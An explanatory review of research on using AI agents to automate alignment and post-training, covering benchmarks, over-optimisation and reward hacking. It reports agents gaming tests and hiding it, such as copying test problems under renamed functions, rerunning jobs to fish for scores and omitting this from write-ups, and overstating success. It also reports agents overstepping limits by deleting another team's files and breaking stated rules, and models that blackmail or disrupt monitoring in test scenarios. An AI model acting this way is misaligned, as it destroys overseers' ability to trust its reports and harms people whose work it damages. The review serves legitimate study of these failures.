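Companies may eventually want to use each model to help align its successor. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

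Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and a Petri audit supplied the score. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 for the released version of Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. That solution used about 2,400 examples, whereas Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs.

This is more encouraging than April's result on Sonnet 4, because the agent's work did improve a model close to one that Anthropic sells. But the 65 per cent comes from the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, and it is the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's ordinary training presumably also covers behaviour that the audit doesn't test. And we can't infer much from a gap of two points on the index about what would happen if the successor were much more capable than the model training it.

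In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed "reliably" from the title and described the failures as "well-characterized". The new wording fairly describes where their evidence applies.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider alignment work that has no such benchmarks. They imagine a company whose AI agents do more and more of its alignment research and aren't secretly working against it. The company eventually needs an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be safe to deploy and, in particular, not to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if every agent did what it was trained to do.

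They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Proving a theorem is crisp, because experts agree on whether the proof works. Deciding what an experiment implies about a future model is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people's judgement is wrong in a consistent direction. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely and wrongly accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

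Physicists corrected that mistake with further experiments, but alignment researchers may not be able to do the same, because the decisive test of a powerful model could be what Griffin calls "unsafe to verify".

Training on reviewers' approval could also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an agent's early work contains 100 statistical slips and 100 badly chosen test scenarios, and reviewers catch 90 of the slips but only 10 of the bad scenarios. If training removes the kinds of mistake that reviewers catch, 10 slips and 90 bad scenarios are left. The work then has half as many mistakes, but nine-tenths of them are the kind reviewers usually miss.

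Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested can see.

### Correct results that add up to a wrong answer

The other danger is that every result is sound and the conclusion is still wrong. Suppose a company initially thinks there is an even chance that its new model is scheming. Its agents run ten studies, each with a 90 per cent chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30 per cent chance if it is scheming. If all ten results are reassuring and the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

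Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes each study as easily as a safe one. Allowing for that possibility, the chance that a model that passes all ten is scheming is about 1 in 11. More studies based on the same theory would hardly change that figure, however cheap they were. The error is in treating the studies as independent, and it can occur even if none of them contains a mistake.

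Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more prone to this than human research, because copies of one model share their training and there will be much more work to combine. They argue for this but don't measure it, and human researchers share many assumptions too. The Anthropic experiments offer some support. In April, agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas. In August, 98 per cent of the methods proposed for sycophancy used the same basic approach. Giving each of five agents a different human idea to start from widened the search only for about the first 20 methods.

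This did little harm in August because the benchmarks could show whether the shared approach worked. Without a score, people might take the agents' agreement as a sign that they were right.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such work, and neither is ready. A developer could train them on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over. But an agent trained to predict the results of honesty tests, for example, learns about honesty only as well as those tests measure it. Or the developer could break a hard question into parts that people can judge. Some parts will still need difficult judgement, and someone has to combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent.

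### How far the experiments answer this

The August experiment answers the worry about undetected mistakes for one kind of work. If an agent claims that its method reduces prompt injection, researchers can test the method on a benchmark the agent has never seen, so they don't have to trust its reasoning. Chen and colleagues chose their problem partly for this reason, citing Bowkis and colleagues' argument. They also had each agent describe its method in writing before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

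April's experiment strengthens this worry. The researchers had a precise score and had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but the agents still surprised them several times with shortcuts. On a fuzzy task, a similar shortcut might look like a good argument, and there would be no answer key to check it against.

Neither experiment tests how to combine evidence. Both also depend on the assumption that the benchmarks measure something worth improving. Chen and colleagues accept that their tests are only proxies for how models behave in use, and that some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, "where feedback is easier to obtain". This is a significant concession to the first view, since they had just shown how much agents can do with a good alignment score.

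### When a safety score measures something else

A benchmark can be cheap and hard to cheat on but still mostly measure capability. In 2024, *Safetywashing* tested how common this was. It combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks into one overall score for each model, then checked how closely the ranking on each safety benchmark followed the ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

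| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
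| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the measures in the first four rows track capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A benchmark's correlation with capability could depend as much on its scoring formula as on its subject. Two common ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy.

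Cheaper scoring with benchmarks like those in the first four rows would make it easier to mislabel capabilities work as safety. This is less of a concern for the August experiment, where the agents had half an hour of training to improve a fixed model and its general skills were also tested. In addition, more capable models did no better in 2024 on several of the failures the agents worked on, including sycophancy and jailbreaks. But *Safetywashing* doubts that a rule requiring a fixed model would last, because developers have often ignored such rules once a benchmark became popular.

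A property can still be important despite the correlation, but the correlation suggests that it will improve anyway as models get better, so alignment researchers might do more good elsewhere.

### Later tests

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another. BBQ, a popular test of bias, includes questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that we can't know. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests better than rankings on other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new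 model.

Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and the two kinds of test clearly measured different things. This fits the August experiment, where agents could easily raise a safety score by making a model refuse more.

Desai and colleagues also looked at how a test's format affects its results, using tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They could predict how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models from whether a language model did the grading, but not from whether the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. A benchmark that uses AI judges to score alignment cheaply may therefore partly measure how well a model's answers suit that kind of judge.

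Benchmarks for agents have different problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four of them. In one, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, better than five of the 21 models with usable results.

The benchmarks also disagreed about which models were safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked best of the 18 models on one benchmark for not completing harmful tasks, but on another it recognised only 4 per cent of harmless records as harmless. Its top ranking may partly reflect incompetence, because that benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

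Wang and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's knowledge and its safety. Models with more knowledge completed more ordinary tasks. Among the first 21 models tested, those with more knowledge were also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but this link was much weaker in a group of 40. So these agent benchmarks measure several different things, not just capability, and a company that publishes results from only one can look safer or less safe depending on which it picks.

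*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 134 models. Eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities, and how strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to the ability measured by TruthfulQA. This may help explain why agents with only one benchmark to improve found fixes that didn't carry over.

### Which alignment work has a cheap score

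Alignment work falls into roughly three groups by how easily anyone can score it.

| Kind of work | How to score it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a cheap score** | | |
| Reducing known failures, such as flattery or prompt injection | Several benchmarks, some of them hidden, with checks for needless refusals and lost skills | Researchers must replace tests as models improve |
| Learning from flawed supervision | PGR, with the correct answers hidden | Success may not carry over to questions nobody can answer |
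| **Might get one** | | |
| Preventing failures that appear only in work lasting days | Long simulated jobs | Each test takes a lot of computing |
| Judging whether research is sound | Finished studies that the agent hasn't seen | There are few suitable studies |
| Combining related evidence | Forecasts of related events whose outcomes are known | Skill at forecasting may not carry over to safety |
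| **Has none** | | |
| Finding failures that nobody has thought of | None | Nobody knows what to test for |
| Knowing whether good behaviour would survive real power | None | The direct test could be catastrophic |

Work in the first group will still need new tests. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 5 and 90 per cent on it, because outside that range there was too little to learn from. A more capable model will pass many of today's tests before anyone tries to fix it.

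In the second group, the price of a score depends mostly on how much computing it takes. Testing 150 methods at half an hour each takes one chip about three days. If a failure showed up only after an agent had worked for three days, 150 tests on the same chip would take well over a year, even if judging the results took no time. A developer with many chips could run the tests at once, but it would still pay for all the chip time.

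The score for judging research would come from experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project and see whether it reaches the original team's result. They could also ask people from outside a field to judge difficult work with an agent's help, much as Carlsmith suggests for physics. Such tests could be cheap to repeat once the material was assembled, but the evidence would be just as indirect.

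Work can also move between groups. Prompt injection was once among the failures that nobody had thought of. It now has several benchmarks, and agents made large improvements on it within two days. Recognising the failure and building a good test for it were the slow steps, and cheaper judgements do little to speed them up.

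## What happens when a cheap score is optimised hard

Training a model hard against a cheap score can make it worse, even in alignment work. A score never exactly matches what people want, and the mismatch matters more the longer the model trains on that score. Repairing the damage may then use up part of what the developer saved on judgements.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harmless case at OpenAI. To give ChatGPT more personality, the company built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models in training learned to mention them. OpenAI used those models' answers to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

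### Where true quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which they called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people to judge the answers would have taken too many judgements, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the results. They then trained a language model to score well on a small reward model, and checked its answers with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but after a while the large model's score began to fall while the small model's kept rising.

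Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true quality, and d measures how far training has moved the language model from where it started. d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains wear off. This β is different from the β in the earlier training formula, which is the penalty strength.

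Quality peaks where log d equals α/β − 1. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the peak is at a distance d of about 4.5. The table compares this grader with a better one, for which β is 0.3.

| Distance from the starting model | True gain, β = 0.4 | True gain, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4.5 | 1.8 (peak) | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 10.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 (peak) |
| 12.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
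| 20 | −4.0 | 2.0 |

Whatever the values of α and β, a model trained about 2.7 times as far as the peak ends up no better than when it began. The developer can't see this in the cheap score, which is still rising.

In the experiments, β fell steadily as the small reward model got larger, while α hardly changed. A better reward model therefore lets a developer train further and gain more. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't raise the peak in these tests. It had a similar effect to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

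They also warn that the curve may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a grader, which theirs couldn't. And because their large reward model was right by definition, the curve leaves out the errors real labellers can make by preferring an answer that only looks good.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), reports that the curve follows the same formula for methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, didn't solve the problem.

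In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) gave a formula for how much it helps to collect more comparisons, which Gao and colleagues couldn't determine. In the formula, the best attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They proved this for a simplified case, then tested it with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a much larger reward model as the judge. The formula fitted well, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

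The best attainable gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. At a cent each, 10,000 comparisons cost $100 and a million cost $10,000. If we leave out the formula's constants, the extra $9,900 raises the best attainable gain by about 22 per cent. This supports the view that further price cuts achieve little once feedback is cheap. The estimate may even overstate what AI judges can achieve, because the labels in this experiment came from the same reward model that defined true quality and so had no bias of their own.

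### Stopping to ask an expert

A developer can also stop before quality falls, collect new judgements of the model's latest answers, and train a new grader on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into k equal rounds should add β d log k to the gain. In the example with β at 0.4, training to a distance of 8 in one round gives a gain of 1.3, while four rounds of distance 2 give a total of about 5.8. The calculation assumes that every new grader is as good as the first, which may be optimistic.

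In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried this on two fuzzy tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the best first experiment for an alignment research proposal. A copy of each model served as its cheap grader. Stronger Claude models took the place of human experts and wrote a detailed critique with each score.

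Training directly on the expert's scores gave the best results, but for the stories it took roughly 150,000 judgements. Ye and Benton measured how much of that improvement they could get with fewer.

| Grader | Stories: share of improvement | Research plans: share of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Cheap grader with rubrics based on expert critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
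| Cheap grader retrained on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Cheap grader retrained on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubrics helped with the stories, but mostly in the first round. After the model had trained against one rubric, rewriting that rubric hardly improved the grader. Retraining the grader worked much better over several rounds, so whether Gao and colleagues' assumption holds seems to depend on how the developer updates it.

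The expert's critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader that learned only from the scores went wrong within 200 training steps of every update. With the same amount of data, a grader that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that learned from both. A human expert could therefore skip the scoring and just explain what is wrong with an answer.

Timing also matters, because Ye and Benton found it hard to undo over-optimisation once it had happened. In the rubric experiments, they used most of their expert judgements to check for over-optimisation and to choose between graders.

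These results suggest that a limited supply of expert feedback is very valuable, since each judgement can replace ten or more. Banerjee and colleagues got poor results when they pooled human and synthetic labels, but here the expert corrects the cheap grader.

Training still requires a substantial number of expert judgements. The lighter method for research plans started with 3,000 and added 1,500 with each update. If a person took half an hour over each plan, the first batch would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers, it would cost $225,000. A large company can afford that for a task it cares about, but most academic alignment groups can't.

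The experiment has only one or two runs per method and uses a model as its expert. It shows that Haiku learned to write plans that Claude Opus 4.5 rates highly. Human experts would introduce the shared errors of judgement that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### How often released models cheat

Reward hacking is a more blatant way to raise a score, because the model exploits the grader instead of doing the task. Many released models do it, though at vastly different rates.

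Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

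OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's own models also varied, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. All these developers use a lot of automatic feedback, so using it doesn't seem to make a high rate of cheating unavoidable.

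A low cheating rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 cybersecurity runs per model, including 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. CyberScoop reports that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and that AISI's researchers suspect training and alignment methods affect the rate. Other studies that Rogero reviews are split on whether capability makes cheating more common.

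Asking models not to cheat reduces cheating, but not enough. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges, with and without warnings against cheating. Without a warning, 37 per cent of passes involved cheating, and excluding those passes lowers the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent. The strictest warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system.

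Cheating is a particular problem on hard tasks, where training has few honest successes to reward. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 passes by exploiting a flaw in the grader. If the model solves the task honestly in another 50, about 2 per cent of the passes are cheats. If it solves the task honestly in only 2, a third of the passes are cheats, and training rewards them as much as the honest ones. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, so developers do train on tasks this hard.

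### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

Rogero recounts a November 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to exploit flawed coding tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

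In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect outside Anthropic. They made the tests for 103 coding problems wrong, then trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to pass them. They also gave it hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Afterwards they put the model in invented situations where it could, for example, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Misconduct increased as the model learned to cheat, but did not increase in runs where it never learned to.

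Fixing the flaws in the tests prevented most of the spread. So did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Models trained with this prompt still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were about the same as those of models that hadn't. This may be because a model with permission to cheat is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to ignore what people want.

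A third measure made the model's misconduct worse. Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model then said it approved of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. Someone who relied only on the model's stated beliefs as a cheap alignment score would have wrongly concluded that the documents worked.

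Inoculation prompting takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't work reliably. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can hide this kind of misconduct until something in the context triggers it. The open-model experiment gave the model hints and used tests that were impossible to pass honestly, so it doesn't measure how much ordinary training spreads misconduct.

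Cheating can spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. With nothing to copy, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. An AI reviewer's rejection reduced this to 34 per cent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70 per cent) than those that had seen an empty record (32 per cent).

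Teams of automated alignment researchers share their work in much the same way, and Anthropic's automated researchers had already found ways to exploit their score. If one agent's trick appears in a shared forum, the others may copy it before anyone disqualifies the entry.

### Who pays for the repairs

Builders repair each task many times because loopholes in a grader are hard to foresee. A coding task may look sound until a model finds a later version of the project that contains the solution. Barber and Denain's interviewees still put resistance to cheating first, even though models' behaviour had improved over the previous year.

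Repairs to a grader don't last, either. The Qwen Team (2026) studied four kinds of grader for coding agents in *The Verification Horizon* and concluded that no fixed one stays effective as models improve. Rogero describes an earlier Qwen project in which the developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agents tried other commands to get round the block. The price of a single judgement excludes the cost of repeated repairs, so automatic feedback looks cheaper than it is.

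Developers have a commercial reason to pay for the maintenance, though, because customers don't want a coding model that cheats. The Qwen Team reports that better graders reduced cheating and also improved results on several benchmarks. If fixing the tests also stops misconduct from spreading, as in Jose and Stastny's experiment, a company that only wants a better coding model will also pay for some alignment.

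Reward hacking can slow capabilities research too. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a 2026 commentary, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning after seeing what its models were learning from the training data. If so, bad feedback delayed the company's work and cost it money, which counts somewhat against the view that cheap feedback mainly speeds up capabilities.

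But companies have much less reason to fix faults that don't hurt sales. Gray Swan found sycophancy in 17.0 per cent of its tests of Gemini 4 Hydrogen and dark patterns, which manipulate users against their own interests, in 30.7 per cent. Users may enjoy flattery even when it misleads them, and they may stay longer with an assistant that manipulates them. A company that trains on user approval could therefore make both faults worse while its sales rise.

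Customers also can't complain about problems they don't notice. The research group Transluce, whose work Rogero summarises, found coding agents in real use that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and a programmer who believes such an agent's report has no reason to ask for a refund. In AISI's tests, when a user challenged models that had cheated, the models said the cheating was wrong less than half the time.

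Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from sites that programmers use, and gives a rough idea of the faults people notice. An AI classifier labelled 622 of the reports as destructive actions, 328 as sycophancy and 15 as hidden backdoors. Nobody has verified the reports, and the numbers don't show how common each fault is, because users notice a deleted folder more easily than a well-hidden backdoor.

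A company guided by complaints from chat users could also have missed the misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues' models still showed on complex tasks.

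## How close post-training is to running without people

Someone usually has to notice that a grader is faulty before anyone can repair it. To run post-training without people, a developer would need AI to notice such faults and do everything else that turns a pretrained model into a product.

A fully automated post-training pipeline would start with a pretrained model and a supply of chips and end with a released product, without a person making any decisions. Suppose a developer wants a model that helps pharmacists. The developer has to choose goals, such as spotting dangerous drug combinations and admitting doubt, then make practice tasks, grade the model's attempts and run the training. Next, it has to check that higher scores mean better help for pharmacists, and that the model hasn't lost other skills or learned to cheat. Finally, it has to decide whether to release the model.

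| Step | What AI does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Compares research proposals, less reliably than experts | Decide what the model should be good at and how it should behave |
| Making tasks | Turns existing software projects into tasks and writes practice examples | Write most of the expert tasks and rubrics |
| Grading | Scores most attempts | Supply answer keys and criteria, and correct samples |
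| Training | Runs whole jobs and repairs them when they fail | Set the budget and sometimes change the method |
| Checking | Runs tests and flags suspected cheating | Confirm the cheating, examine the agents' claims and build new tests |
| Deciding to release | Picks which trained version to keep | Accept the risk of giving it to users |

Agents have made the most visible progress on training. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoTrainess* that even training is more than a coding problem. An agent has to plan its experiments, prepare suitable data, keep training jobs stable, test intermediate versions and keep track of all this for many hours.

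### Ten hours on one chip

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much post-training an agent can do alone. In the results reported in March, each agent had 28 assignments, one for each pairing of four small pretrained models with seven benchmarks. For each assignment, the agent had ten hours on one H100, a chip used for AI training, to improve the model's score on the benchmark. It got internet access but no training data or starter code.

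In one of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 4B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Before training, the model failed all 20 problems the agent tried it on. The agent searched for a dataset, wrote a filter to keep out the test questions, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The job hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38 per cent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing file, and trained again on 30,000. The final model solved 37 per cent of the problems, and the agent's model fees were $4.62.

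Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent overall, with a weighted average of 23.2 per cent. The models averaged 7.5 per cent before any post-training and 51.1 per cent after post-training by their makers.

| Benchmark | Untrained | After Opus 4.6's training | Makers' versions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving commands to other software | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
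| School arithmetic | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Programming | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

Much of this improvement was basic, because a pretrained model often produces the right answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models' average rose to 18.1 per cent without further training. That rise was about two-thirds of what Opus 4.6 gained by training them. The science result is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing would score 25 per cent.

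The agents did best on tasks where a program can check for one exact command, and worst on creative writing, where an AI judge compared the model's work with another model's. Ease of grading can't fully explain this, because competition mathematics hardly improved despite having an answer key, which is little help when a model almost never gets the right answer. The agents also seldom used reinforcement learning. They all relied mainly on training the model to imitate example answers, and Opus 4.6 added reinforcement learning in only 3 per cent of its assignments.

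AI agents sometimes train a model to do better on a narrow task than its developer's own version. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to give software commands correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Google's version. But the agent was training Gemma for that one test, while Google was building a general assistant, and PostTrainBench doesn't measure whether Gemma got worse at other tasks.

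Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9 per cent, less than half of Opus 4.6's score roughly six months later. The version of *PostTrainBench* presented at the machine learning conference ICML gives a best result of 27.9 per cent, and by August 2026 agents had passed 36 per cent.

With more computing power, agents have also trained larger models. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues) describes a system at Amazon that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. The system proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, started the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The model scored 0.86 in a public reasoning contest run by the chipmaker NVIDIA, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained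 a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. These are strong results for the middle of the pipeline, but in the contest NVIDIA had already chosen the goal and built the grader.

### Agents that cheat while training others

Rank and colleagues forbade the agents to train on test questions or to submit a different model. An AI judge looked for violations, and any run it flagged got the untrained model's score. Opus 4.6 scored highest and also had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags.

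Another agent, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train a model and then submitted the model maker's finished version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted two and a half hours into a run that it wasn't allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data, but it did so anyway after several more hours of failed attempts. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

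An unattended pipeline would need a reliable check on the agents that do the training as well as on the model they train. Rank and colleagues used a model to check for cheating, and they accept that it may have missed some cases and flagged some honest work.

### Sticking with the first plan

A final score doesn't show why a run stalled. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons in the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. They separated an agent's strategy (its training method, data source and order of stages) from its execution, which includes fixing bugs, formatting data and adjusting the learning rate.

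They conclude that agents execute reliably but are limited mainly by how rarely they change strategy. Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, usually started by adjusting all of a model's weights to imitate example answers. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex CLI, usually trained a small set of added weights instead. This choice depended much more on the agent than on the task. Strategy changed in only 74 (2.1 per cent) of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs. Even in competition mathematics, where final scores stayed close to zero, no type of agent changed strategy more than about 11 per cent of the time.

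"Reliably" needs qualifying, because Lim and colleagues could not verify that any training started in 438 of the 1,338 runs. The sample includes many weaker agents, and Rank and colleagues describe some that quit early without producing a usable model.

Lim and colleagues then tried to get Opus 4.6 to change its strategy. They gave it a journal for recording results, a library of advice on training software, and a second agent that diagnosed each trained version. With these additions, Opus 4.6 closed 75.1 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and the version trained by the model's maker on three benchmarks, up from 48.6 per cent. It followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming benchmark, it recorded in the journal that imitation had stopped helping and wrote a script for reinforcement learning, but never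 ran it.

A person could improve the result with one instruction. The researchers copied a half-finished run on each benchmark and told the copy to switch to a particular alternative. With the same time remaining, the copy beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.4 points. When they asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its plan every time. When a person reviewed the plan before training began, the agent stuck to the revised plan just as firmly.

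This is good evidence that agents miss useful changes of direction, but it doesn't show that execution is nearly solved. The journal, advice and diagnoses greatly improved results without any change of strategy. The researchers also chose when to intervene and what to suggest, did so on one run per benchmark, and didn't measure how often human engineers would change direction within ten hours. They used Opus 4.6 because newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, gave very uneven results in early trials or trained on the test questions, so a stronger model may not be easier to leave unattended.

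Lim and colleagues suggest a way to train this kind of judgement. A developer could copy a run partway through, let one copy continue and the other switch strategies, and reward the choice that led to the better score. The grading would cost almost nothing, but each comparison would need two runs instead of one. Most of the cost of feedback on strategy is therefore computing, which a cheaper judge can't reduce.

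### Finding a new method

Two tests from October 2026 seem to give opposite answers about whether AI can do the research behind post-training. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that agents did poorly in one of these tests, run at Epoch AI. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had to find a new post-training technique that would improve on a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the agents' gains with those of the self-distillation method from Hübotter and colleagues, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the error message. Neither agent had seen the Hübotter paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time.

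Judged generously, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure falls to 15 per cent if we compare at equal training time and count only gains made within the rules. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, which is effectively nothing.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a good one. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. The people running the test had to check every result themselves.

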